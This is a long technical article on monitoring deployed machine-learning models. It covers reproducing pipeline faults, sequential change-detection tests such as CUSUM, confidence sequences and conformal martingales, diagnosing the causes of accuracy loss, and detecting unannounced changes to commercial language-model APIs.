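They added such faults to real data that already contained population changes: 12 public data sets from a benchmark called TableShift, and records of subscriptions, trips and loans. The models were linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks. With missing data, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

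| What the estimate reproduces | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assume no change) | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting on all inputs | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Population change only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes also gave the smallest error in most of the other comparisons. The exceptions were F1 on the loan data, where assuming no change or reproducing only the fault did better, and one measure on the subscription data with out-of-date snapshots. The benefit was largest for trip durations when mappings or units had changed. There, estimates of the model's prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, were off by an average of 0.014, compared with 0.131 when assuming no change.

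The method depends on an instrumented pipeline. Besides the log of joins and table ages, the operator needs to know which software version processed each case and, for a changed mapping, the original values. Leest and colleagues say that current data tools hold much of this information, but in their main experiments they assumed that the operator had already identified every fault. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the average error fell with each additional fault that the estimate reproduced. They did not test what happens if the operator identifies the wrong fault, or try the method on a live system. All their data were tabular, and their pipelines were simpler than many real ones.

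The population weights also assume that, among cases alike in the unaffected variables, the other inputs and the outcomes are distributed as before. In a 12-week illustration with the subscription data, the combined estimate had a smaller average error than importance weighting, but it missed a sharp drop in F1 in week 8. The share of users who left had almost doubled since the week before, for reasons that Leest and colleagues could not determine. The drop also occurred without the added faults, and an operator relying on the estimate would have had to wait 37 days for the labels before discovering it.

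## Testing repeatedly without accumulating false alarms

A 5% risk of a false alarm may be acceptable for a single test, but a monitor repeats its test every day. If the daily tests are independent and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, within 30 days and 99% within 90 days.

If each day's test pools all the labels collected so far, false alarms accumulate more slowly because the tests overlap, but they still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 unchanging streams of 1,000 observations each and calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit for the average, with a 10% error rate. When they checked the limit only once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. When they recalculated it as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in well over 10% of the streams.

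The operator could make each test stricter. For 30 planned tests, the Bonferroni correction sets the level of each at 5%/30, or 0.17%. A monitor with no end date has to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests. One way is to give test i a share proportional to 1/i², which leaves 3% for the first day, 0.0034% for the thirtieth and 0.00002% for the last day of the first year. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this and a version that halves the level at each test. Both gave looser limits than a method designed for continuous checking, and with halving, the limit did not tighten as data accumulated. Hennhöfer and colleagues similarly note that when many inputs are screened, a stricter level for each test also causes genuine anomalies to be missed.

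### Two ways to limit false alarms

The operator can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for instance to 1% over the monitor's whole life, or require a long average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* explains why a monitor that does the first cannot have a finite average run length. If there is a 99% chance that an unchanged stream never triggers an alarm, the average wait is infinite. The daily 5% test has an average run length of 20 days and, like any monitor with a finite average run length, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

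A lifetime limit suits alarms with drastic consequences, such as taking a medical system out of service. However, the monitor must require stronger evidence as time passes, so it detects late changes more slowly. A long average run length suits alarms that take up two days of an analyst's time, because the team can plan for one a year.

False alarms can still come early even when the average time to a false alarm is long, as the simulations of the "variable" schedule showed, so an operator should also want a limit on early ones.

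### CUSUM on audit labels

The CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each correct answer. The operator chooses the normal error rate and the raised error rate that the chart should detect. For a fall in the invented classifier's accuracy from 90% to 85%, these are 10% and 15%, and the steps are

error: ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405

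correct answer: ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057.

Each step is the logarithm of the result's probability at the raised rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. After every audit label, the operator adds the step to the score and resets the score to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

On a normal day, with 5 errors among 50 labels, the steps add up to about −0.5, so the score stays near zero. A day with 10 errors adds 1.8. One such day would trigger the simple daily test, but the CUSUM triggers only after several in close succession or a longer run of moderately bad days.

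A threshold of ln 18,250, or 9.81, guarantees an average run length of at least 18,250 labels, which is a year of audits. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the labels since some starting point are at the two error rates. The score uses the starting point that gives the largest ratio. If the error rate is still 10%, the ratio from any one starting point has at most a 1 in 18,250 chance of ever reaching 18,250. A result that Lorden published in 1971, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also use, shows that this bound implies the guaranteed average run length. The first 30 days contain 1,500 starting points, and adding up their probabilities shows that the chance of a false alarm in that period is at most 1,500/18,250, or 8%.

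When accuracy falls to 85%, the score rises by 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122 per label on average. Dividing 9.81 by 0.0122 gives a delay of roughly 800 labels, or 16 days. The real average delay is slightly shorter because the score cannot drop below zero. The single test in the monitoring plan needed 253 labels for the same fall in accuracy, but it allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the operator used it.

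The alarm comes after about eight days if accuracy falls to 82.5%, and after about six weeks if it falls to 87%. An error rate below 12.4% fits the chart's 10% rate better than its 15% rate, so the score falls on average and an alarm could take many months. An operator who can tolerate a two-point drop in accuracy might prefer to set the chart's normal error rate at 12% instead of 10%. Detecting a fall to 85% accuracy would then take about 2,500 labels, or seven weeks.

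The guarantee is very conservative. At a threshold of 9.81, an approximate calculation gives an actual average run length of nearly two million labels, or more than a century of audits. The operator could instead simulate an unchanged stream to find the threshold that gives an average of one year between false alarms. That threshold is about 5.2, and it cuts the delay in detecting a fall in accuracy to 85% to about a week. But the false alarm rate at the lower threshold depends heavily on the 10% error rate, which is an estimate from 5,000 cases. If the true error rate had been 10.8% all along, false alarms would come about every four months at the lower threshold, though they would still be years apart at the higher one.

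A separate CUSUM can track the true outcomes. At 1,000 outcomes a day, a year brings 365,000, so the threshold is ln 365,000, or 12.8. The chart would reach it around day 31, about a day after the first affected outcomes arrived. The audits therefore detect a five-point fall about two weeks sooner.

Separate charts for groups A and B need higher thresholds to average a year between false alarms overall. Setting each chart to average at least two years between false alarms is enough. Group B gets about 10 audit labels a day, or 7,300 in two years, so its threshold is 8.9. Detecting a fall in its accuracy from 70% to 60% then takes nearly 400 labels, or 39 days.

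### DDM and ADWIN

Much software for data streams includes two other methods that monitor errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and three co-authors published in 2004, tracks the overall error rate p and its standard error s, and stores their values from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p plus twice the stored s, and reports drift when it exceeds the stored p plus three times the stored s.

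DDM is easy to implement and needs no pre-deployment estimate of the error rate. But p is an average over all the data since the last reset, so DDM reacts slowly after a long stable period. If the invented classifier's observed error rate had stayed at exactly 10% for 100 days, DDM would need about 21 days to report a fall in accuracy to 85%. If it had stayed at 10% for a year, DDM would need about 36 days. Slow drift is even harder to detect, because it raises the average only gradually. The multiples of two and three also do not correspond to any stated false-alarm rate over a long run, because each new value is another chance for a false alarm, and the minimum it is compared with may be low by chance.

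Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") in 2007. The method keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many points, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at each split. If the averages differ by more than a statistical bound, it drops the older part and reports a change. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator does not have to choose its length.

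ADWIN guarantees a limit on the probability of a false alarm, but only at each step. At 50 labels a day, a limit of 0.1% per label would permit up to 18 false alarms a year, although the bound is conservative and the real number would usually be much lower. ADWIN also raises an alarm when accuracy improves. Like any method with a rolling reference, it compares new data only with the recent past, so after it drops the old data, lower accuracy becomes the new baseline.

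### A bound on the error rate that holds at all times

Neither method tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with two confidence bounds. The first is U, the upper bound on the original error rate from the monitoring plan. The second is a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment, which the operator updates with each new label. The alarm sounds when

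L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. An ordinary 97.5% bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong each time someone calculates it. L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that has a 97.5% chance of being right at every time simultaneously. If U also has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator looks.

Wald's older sequential test also lets the operator check the data repeatedly, but the operator has to know the probability distributions in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method requires only that the cases be independent and that the loss have upper and lower limits.

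Imaginary betting is one way to construct such a bound. To test whether the error rate could still be 12.9%, the operator starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the rate is higher. A bet designed for an error rate of 17.5% multiplies the capital by 0.175/0.129 = 1.36 after an error and by 0.825/0.871 = 0.95 after a correct answer. If the error rate is 12.9%, the gains and losses balance on average. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. If it reaches 40, the operator can reject 12.9% with 97.5% confidence. L_t is the lowest error rate that the operator has not yet rejected in this way.

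The alarm threshold for the invented classifier is an error rate of 12.9%, which is an upper bound of 10.9% plus the two-point tolerance. The upper bound comes from an exact binomial calculation on 500 errors in 5,000 reference cases, and is a point lower than the Hoeffding bound in the monitoring plan. If accuracy is 82.5% from the first day, the capital reaches 40 after about 430 labels, or nine days. If accuracy is 85%, even the best fixed bet takes about 1,960 labels, or 39 days. Real methods take longer because they have to learn from earlier labels how much to bet.

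In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the proportions of two overlapping classes and tested whether the error rate rose by more than five percentage points. They ran 250 repetitions for each of 20 class proportions, with up to 2,000 labelled cases. Tests using bounds that account for the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts more often and sooner than those using Hoeffding-type bounds, and the betting bound was the most powerful.

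The betting bound requires the error rate to stay constant during deployment. For gradual drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound that lets the error rate vary from case to case. They raised the share of one class from 25% to 85%, in steps of ten percentage points after every 200 cases, and the test consistently detected the harmful drift.

They also tested a network that gives a set of possible labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph, designed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. They added three intensities of artificial fog and allowed a rise of five percentage points in the share of sets that missed the correct label. Only the densest fog consistently triggered an alarm. When they had the network give larger sets, fog raised the miss rate less.

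The test is less useful for a network that has worked well for a long time, because L_t concerns the average error rate since deployment. If the invented classifier runs normally for 200 days and its accuracy then drops to 82.5%, that average takes another 126 days to pass 12.9%, and the alarm would come even later.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. The CUSUM works on the same principle, and in both cases the guarantee is about the average run length instead of the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If each test has a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the combination has an average run length of at least 1/δ. To guarantee an average of 18,250 labels, each test needs a δ of about 0.005% instead of 5%. The number of tests to update also grows with every label, although this hardly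 matters at 50 labels a day.

### When most labels are missing

Amoukou and colleagues adapted this test in 2024 for deployed systems that receive no labels. The adapted test uses their second model's error predictions instead of the true errors, but only to separate high-error cases from low-error ones.

The method uses labelled reference data to choose two cut-offs, one for the true error and one for the predicted error. A case counts as high-error if its true error exceeds the first cut-off, and is flagged if its predicted error exceeds the second. From a grid of possible pairs, the method considers those for which at most, say, 20% of flagged cases are false positives, and picks the pair that catches the most high-error cases. In use, the monitor calculates a lower bound, valid at all times, on the share of flagged cases. It raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the share of high-error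 cases in the reference data by more than the tolerance plus some corrections for uncertainty.

The comparison protects against false alarms but makes the test insensitive. Suppose the second model flags half of the invented classifier's errors, plus correct answers amounting to 2% of all cases. On a normal day it flags 5% + 2% = 7% of cases. The reference error rate is 10%, so with a tolerance of two points, the flagged share must exceed 12% to raise an alarm. If the second model still flags half of the errors, the true error rate has to pass 20% before that happens, even without any allowance for uncertainty.

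With a few true labels, the monitor needs no assumption about the second model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, from 2026, combines Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small labelled sample to correct predictions. At each step, the monitor needs at least one true label and a batch of unlabelled cases. The weight on the predictions can change over time, but the monitor must calculate it from earlier steps only. With this restriction, the false-alarm limit holds however bad the predictions are, and bad predictions only delay the alarm.

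In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. The first experiment added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 images, so that the average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test using labels alone did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor from 2025 raised no alarm in the period tested. When the monitored network supplied its own predictions, with squared error as the loss, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 790.

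The second experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several benchmarks. From step 200 the questions became harder, and the average loss passed the limit at step 280. Labels alone gave an alarm at about step 530. The combined method's average depended on which model supplied the predictions:

| Model supplying the predictions | Alarm with a fixed weight | Alarm with an adaptive weight |
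|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best predictor, the delay after step 280 fell from about 250 steps to 170, a modest improvement for 15 extra cases per label. The improvement is probably limited in part because a corrected estimate can range more widely than a single loss (from −1 to 2 at full weight), and the bound has to allow for this. Most of the experiments used a total false-alarm limit of 25%, far looser than most operators would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays. Like the original test, the method tracks the average since monitoring began, so a long good period makes it slower to raise an alarm.

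### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe it as a gambler's wealth, and Vovk and colleagues use it to decide when to retrain. The gambler bets against exchangeability using conformal p-values, which rank each new score among earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable and the calculation breaks ties at random, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and earlier p-values do not help to predict it.

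A betting function states by how much each possible p-value multiplies the capital. It is fair if its average over the interval from 0 to 1 is one. An example is

f(p) = 0.5/√p,

which pays off when p-values are small. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row take the capital from 1 to 125. That is past 100, the alarm level for a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm.

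The size of the reference set limits how small a p-value can be, and therefore how much one strange case can increase the capital. A single case can multiply the capital by at most 3.6 with 50 reference scores, and by at most 35 with 5,000.

A gambler who bets against a true hypothesis usually loses. With the bet above, the logarithm of the capital falls by an average of 0.193 per normal case, so after a day of 1,000 cases the capital is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴. Later evidence has to make up this loss first. Suppose the invented classifier's inputs are normal for 30 days, and then a fault makes p-values of 0.01 or less ten times as common, in a pattern that suits the bet perfectly. The logarithm then rises by 0.307 per case, but it must rise by 5,794 to bring the capital back to 1. That takes about 18,900 cases, or 19 days, and the recovery would take even longer because the faulty cases would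 change the ranking.

### Restarting the bets

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, from September 2026, proves that this delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. It proposes starting a new bet at every case and combining the results. If the goal is to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the starting stakes must add up to no more than 1, so later bets start with less. If the goal is instead to guarantee an average run length, every bet can start with 1.

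In the faulty-input example, a bet that starts on day 31 has a stake of about three ten-millionths under the paper's default rule. For the bet's value to reach 100, its natural logarithm has to rise by about 19.6, which takes around 64 cases instead of 18,900. In the paper's simulations, normally distributed data shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 5%. When the shift came latest, the restarted method detected it about 350 times as fast as the ordinary one.

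Vovk and colleagues had already used a conformal CUSUM, which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. With a single fixed betting function, this is the same as restarting at every case. The CUSUM can still be slow to detect a change that the function does not suit. If a sensor gets stuck at a typical reading, the p-values cluster around 0.5, and the bet on small p-values keeps losing because each one multiplies the capital by about 0.7.

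The new method therefore learns what to bet on. It makes a histogram of the p-values in the previous short block, reorders the possible ranks so that recently common ones come last, and spreads its capital over many functions that favour late ranks. Because the reordering depends only on earlier p-values, the new ranks remain uniform if nothing has changed, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

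The paper proves that the average delay of this learned version grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, or of the required average run length. The delay is inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the new data from the old. For late changes, no method with the same false-alarm guarantee can achieve a delay with a smaller leading term.

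The proof assumes independent cases and a single sudden change from one fixed distribution to another. It does not cover gradual drift, and weekly cycles would violate exchangeability before any fault occurred. The result also concerns changes that come later and later, so that the monitor sees more and more normal data before the change. The paper shows that if the amount of normal data is fixed, no monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms can reliably detect every change, even if it runs forever. This is because, as data from after the change accumulate, the stream looks more and more like an unchanged one with a few odd cases at the start. An operator with 5,000 reference cases will therefore be unable to reliably detect some small changes.

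The amount of computation is another obstacle. For the 30,000th case, which arrives on the classifier's thirtieth day, the algorithm as written makes about 450 million updates. The simulation that showed the 350-fold gain used a simpler version with a fixed score and one betting function. An operator could probably get most of the benefit from restarts and a few different bets, but the optimality proof would no longer apply.

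### Adapting to mild input shift

An ordinary conformal martingale also reacts to benign shifts. *WATCH* addresses this by adjusting the p-values. One martingale monitors only the inputs. When it passes a set level, the main martingale, which uses labelled errors, starts weighting the reference cases with importance weights estimated by a domain classifier. If the estimated weights are right and P(Y|X) has not changed, the adjusted p-values are uniform again and the main martingale is not expected to grow.

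Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data, using a network that predicts an interval for each person. After 500 of 3,000 test cases, they changed the mix of people, which made the intervals contain the true value more often than the intended 90%. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10 images, slight changes in brightness set off the ordinary martingale but not the weighted one. The weighted one did raise an alarm when the change was severe and only 30% of the images were unaltered.

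They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect concept drift. The first two result columns are for methods that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the last two are for methods that guarantee an average run length of 20,000. The comparison applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with no tolerance, to how often the intervals miss.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas | Weighted martingale, restarted | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted |
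|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, the martingale was three to five times as fast as the other test. With restarts, the difference disappeared on one data set and was small on another, so restarting seems to matter more than the choice between these two tests. The martingale can use the exact size of each error, whereas the other test records only whether the interval missed. But the martingale cannot show that the loss exceeds a tolerance, and because it bets on both high and low p-values, it can also respond to an improvement.

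The first four versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values were always independent, but a counterexample with three observations showed that they need not be. Prinster and colleagues corrected the proof, which now also requires that, given the values of the earlier cases, each new case not depend on their order. This holds for the input shifts that *WATCH* adapts to, so the experimental results remain valid. The false-alarm guarantee still depends on correct weights, which the operator can only estimate.

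*WATCH* also raises an alarm for fewer kinds of change than an operator might expect. If group B grows to half of the invented classifier's cases, accuracy falls to 82.5%, but the method can weight the reference cases to match the new mix, and its main martingale then raises no alarm. For a network that predicts intervals, the same weights can widen the intervals and keep them reliable. The invented classifier outputs only a class, so its users would get more wrong answers. Its operator would need a separate CUSUM on the audit labels to detect the fall in accuracy.

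## Diagnosing an alarm and choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Retraining may fix lasting concept drift, but it can do damage if the cause is a failed table join. The analyst should start with quick checks and look for faults that can resemble other changes, such as a failed join.

For the invented classifier, the checks and the time they take are roughly these:

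| Question | Evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a false alarm? | The same test on fresh cases | A day for inputs, about five days for routine audits |
| Is a data pipeline broken? | Join failures, table ages, missing values, software releases | Minutes to hours |
| Has the model changed? | Stored test inputs, run again | Minutes |
| Has the mix of cases changed? | Group counts, and the inputs most typical of the new data | The same day |
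| Has the relation between input and correct output changed? | Recent correct answers, compared within groups | One to three days with extra audits, 30 days without audits |

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a similar order for credit scoring. It tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the loss of performance, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes any remaining loss to the model, as concept drift. That attribution is reliable only if someone has already ruled out a broken pipeline, because the remaining loss would also include the pipeline's effects.

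### False alarms and broken pipelines

To check for a false alarm, the analyst repeats the test on new cases. Suppose real changes begin on 1% of days, and a daily test at the 5% level detects 80% of them. Only about 14% of alarms then come from real changes. If the next day's cases also trigger an alarm, the probability of a real change rises to about 72%. This assumes that the change lasts and that nothing else links the two days. The analyst should therefore check the calendar first, because a long holiday weekend could set off both alarms.

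The pipeline check takes less than a day, so there is no reason to wait for the second test. A fault often starts at a particular hour, perhaps just after a software release, and affects all the variables from one table at once. Lineage records, which list the tables and calculations behind each variable, let the analyst trace the affected variables to a shared source. If the log also marks which cases joined successfully, the analyst can look at those cases alone. If their values are normal, the join probably explains the shift. If their values have changed, the population has probably changed too. This comparison assumes that join failures are unrelated to the type of case.

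Tracing works only for the parts of the pipeline that keep such records, and it does not show how much a fault matters. Leest and colleagues also use their method, which reproduces faults in labelled reference data, to estimate how much a repair would help. They run the model with and without the fault, weighting the cases to match the current population. For missing data in the TableShift data sets, their estimates of the gain in accuracy were off by 0.47 percentage points on average, while assuming no gain was off by 1.48.

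In the subscription example, the size of a fault was a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In one week, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed payment mapping would have helped the most. In another week, replacing an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the customers who left.

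### Checking whether the model has changed

An operator can store 100 inputs at launch, along with the logits the network produced for them, and run the inputs again after an alarm. If the logits match apart from tiny rounding differences, the weights and the software that runs them have almost certainly not changed. Storing the raw records as well lets the analyst test the preparation code in the same way.

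A model supplied by an outside provider is harder to check because the provider can change it without telling customers. Accuracy then falls while the inputs look normal, as also happens under concept drift. To tell the two apart, the operator can write test prompts that resemble the application's real requests, record the correct answers, and send the same prompts every day with the same settings. As with the anchors used to check a judge model, a lasting change in the responses must come from the model or the systems that serve it.

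Comparing the results prompt by prompt makes this test much more sensitive. Suppose a model answered 180 of 200 prompts correctly at launch and answers 170 of the same prompts correctly now, with 12 answers changing from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a p-value of about 13%. The prompt-by-prompt comparison uses only the 14 answers that changed. If the model's accuracy on these prompts had not shifted, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the p-value for a split at least this uneven is 1.3%. An operator who runs the comparison daily still has to control false alarms across the repeated tests.

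### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Researchers tried scheduled testing on ChatGPT soon after its release. *ChatLog* (2023) asked it the same questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly. The best-known results come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind the service. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

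Comparing subgroups changes how GPT-4's result should be interpreted. The test used 500 prime and 500 composite numbers. The published breakdown implies that the June version was right on 99.8% of the composite numbers and 2.4% of the primes. It answered "composite" almost every time, which is enough to score about 50%.

The first version of the study used only primes. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reported that Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers and found no decline. They argued that both versions were guessing, with the March version nearly always answering "prime". In the revised test, the March version scored 84.0% on a balanced set, where always answering "prime" would have scored 50%. This result counts against part of their objection, but the revised test supports their finding about the June version.

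*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, raises the broader objection that a model may have a capability it does not display in response to a particular prompt. Chen and colleagues' results support this. An instruction to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's only from 51.0% to 51.1%. The June version's answers averaged about four characters, compared with 638 in March, so it was evidently ignoring the instruction. The test could not show whether the June version would have solved the problems if asked differently.

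*ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* points out another weakness in the study's measure for code, which recorded whether the code ran but not whether it did what the prompt asked. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

A change in a model's behaviour can be as damaging to an operator as a loss of capability. An application that relied on the March version's step-by-step reasoning would have failed in June either way. But the repair depends on the cause, because a reworded prompt might restore the old behaviour. The two versions had different dates in their names, so the study does not show that a provider secretly changed a model it had promised to keep fixed.

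### Newer evidence on changes by providers

More recent tests are designed to detect unannounced changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where providers offer particular models). They recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so they compared averages over neighbouring sets of 24 replies and flagged only very large differences.

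In a little over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. No provider confirmed any of the changes; two declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from a change in the provider's hardware or software.

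Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model without using log probabilities. They look for prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a small change in the weights can then change which token is more likely. To find these prompts, they send many short random prompts three times each, at the lowest possible randomness, and keep those that get different replies. In tests with known changes, the method had an AUROC of 0.90, while the next-best method that used only replies reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

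Daily probes of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the provider's public changelog directly confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. These probes can detect changes too small to affect an application, so an operator can use them as a cheap trigger for running the full set of scored prompts.

Even a provider can be slow to notice a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models' responses in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, and that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the problems. InfoQ (2025) reports that they at first looked like normal variation.

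Chauvin and colleagues note that, at its peak, a fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a fault affects requests at random, a single daily test prompt has only a 16% chance of encountering it, while 15 prompts have a 93% chance of encountering it at least once. One odd reply is also weak evidence of a fault, so a test for intermittent faults needs many requests spread over the day.

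### Dividing a loss of accuracy

If the pipeline and the model are unchanged, the analyst has to distinguish a change in the mix of cases from a change in the correct answer for a given case. If the relevant groups are known, counting the cases in each may be enough to show whether the mix has changed. If they are not, the analyst can inspect the inputs that a domain classifier scores as most typical of the new data, provided the classifier had enough cases to learn to tell new data from old.

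In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict employment using census data only from people aged 25 or younger. It was 66% accurate on the general population. Their domain classifier relied more on age than on any other variable, which indicated that the training data lacked older people. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.

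They also developed a method for dividing the loss itself. It compares old and new answers on a shared mix of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

where p is the old distribution of inputs and q is the new one. Suppose group B grows from 20% to 50% of the invented classifier's cases, and accuracy on group A falls from 95% to 89%. The shared mix is then 68% group A and 32% group B.

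| Mix of cases | Correct answers | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 90.0% | – |
| Shared | Old | 87.1% | 2.9 points |
| Shared | New | 83.0% | 4.1 points |
| New | New | 79.5% | 3.5 points |

The second step is the loss from concept drift. The first and third steps come from the input shift and add up to 6.4 points. When the groups aren't known, a domain classifier supplies the weights. With equal numbers of old and new cases, each old case's weight is its estimated probability of being new, and each new case's weight is its estimated probability of being old.

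The method needs correct answers from both periods and some overlap between their inputs. It cannot measure concept drift on a new kind of input, because there is no old accuracy to compare against. The division also depends on the mix of inputs used for the comparison. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a formula that measures concept drift on the new mix, which would attribute 3.0 points to concept drift here and 7.5 to the input shift. Both divisions are correct, so a report should state which one it uses.

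A drop in accuracy attributed to concept drift may come from an unrecorded variable. In another experiment by Cai and colleagues, a model trained to predict employment without data on education was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people who looked alike in the recorded data had different chances of being employed in the two states. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia training data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without any new training cases from Maryland.

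*Who experiences large model decay and why?* also searches for subgroups with a large loss and then for the variables that explain the loss. Before the search begins, an expert has to choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth finding. Comparing many subgroups will still probably produce some false differences by chance, so confirming a surprising subgroup requires fresh labels.

*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) also links a decline in performance to individual variables. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides the decline among the separate distributions that generate the data, but the analyst has to supply a diagram of which variables cause which. In simulations with 10,000 cases from each period, its results matched the theoretical values when the diagram was right. If the analyst assumes that the outcome causes the inputs when the inputs actually cause the outcome,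 pure concept drift will generally look like a change in both P(Y) and P(X|Y).

### Matching the response to the cause

A pipeline fault needs to be repaired, and the cases processed during the fault need new predictions. If the operator's own new version of the model caused the decline, going back to the previous version is usually the quickest fix. If an outside provider's update caused it, the operator can revise the prompt, change providers, or request an older version if the provider still offers one.

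Until the cause is known, people or a simpler rule can take over some of the decisions. A rule that does not use a faulty input variable may be less accurate than the network normally is but more accurate than the network with corrupted inputs. The operator needs to know the rule's accuracy on current cases, since the same change may have affected it too. If neither the network nor any substitute is accurate enough for the decision, the operator should withdraw the service.

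Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without retraining the network. It suits a label shift. If fraud rises from 10% to 20% of transactions, the odds of fraud rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so the operator multiplies the predicted odds for every transaction by 2.25. A predicted 40% chance of fraud becomes 60%. The adjustment takes minutes, but it will not help if fraudsters have changed their methods.

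Retraining makes sense when the change is lasting and the operator has enough correct answers to train on. If only the mix of cases has changed, giving more weight to some of the old training cases may be enough. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on data with too many young people, it was 69% accurate on the general population. Reweighting the same data raised its accuracy to 80%. Concept drift usually requires new labels or new variables.

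### When retraining makes matters worse

With too few new cases, the operator cannot train a good network or test it reliably. A week of ordinary audits gives 350 labels. If the operator keeps 100 of them for testing, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a new network that is several points worse than the old one could easily look better.

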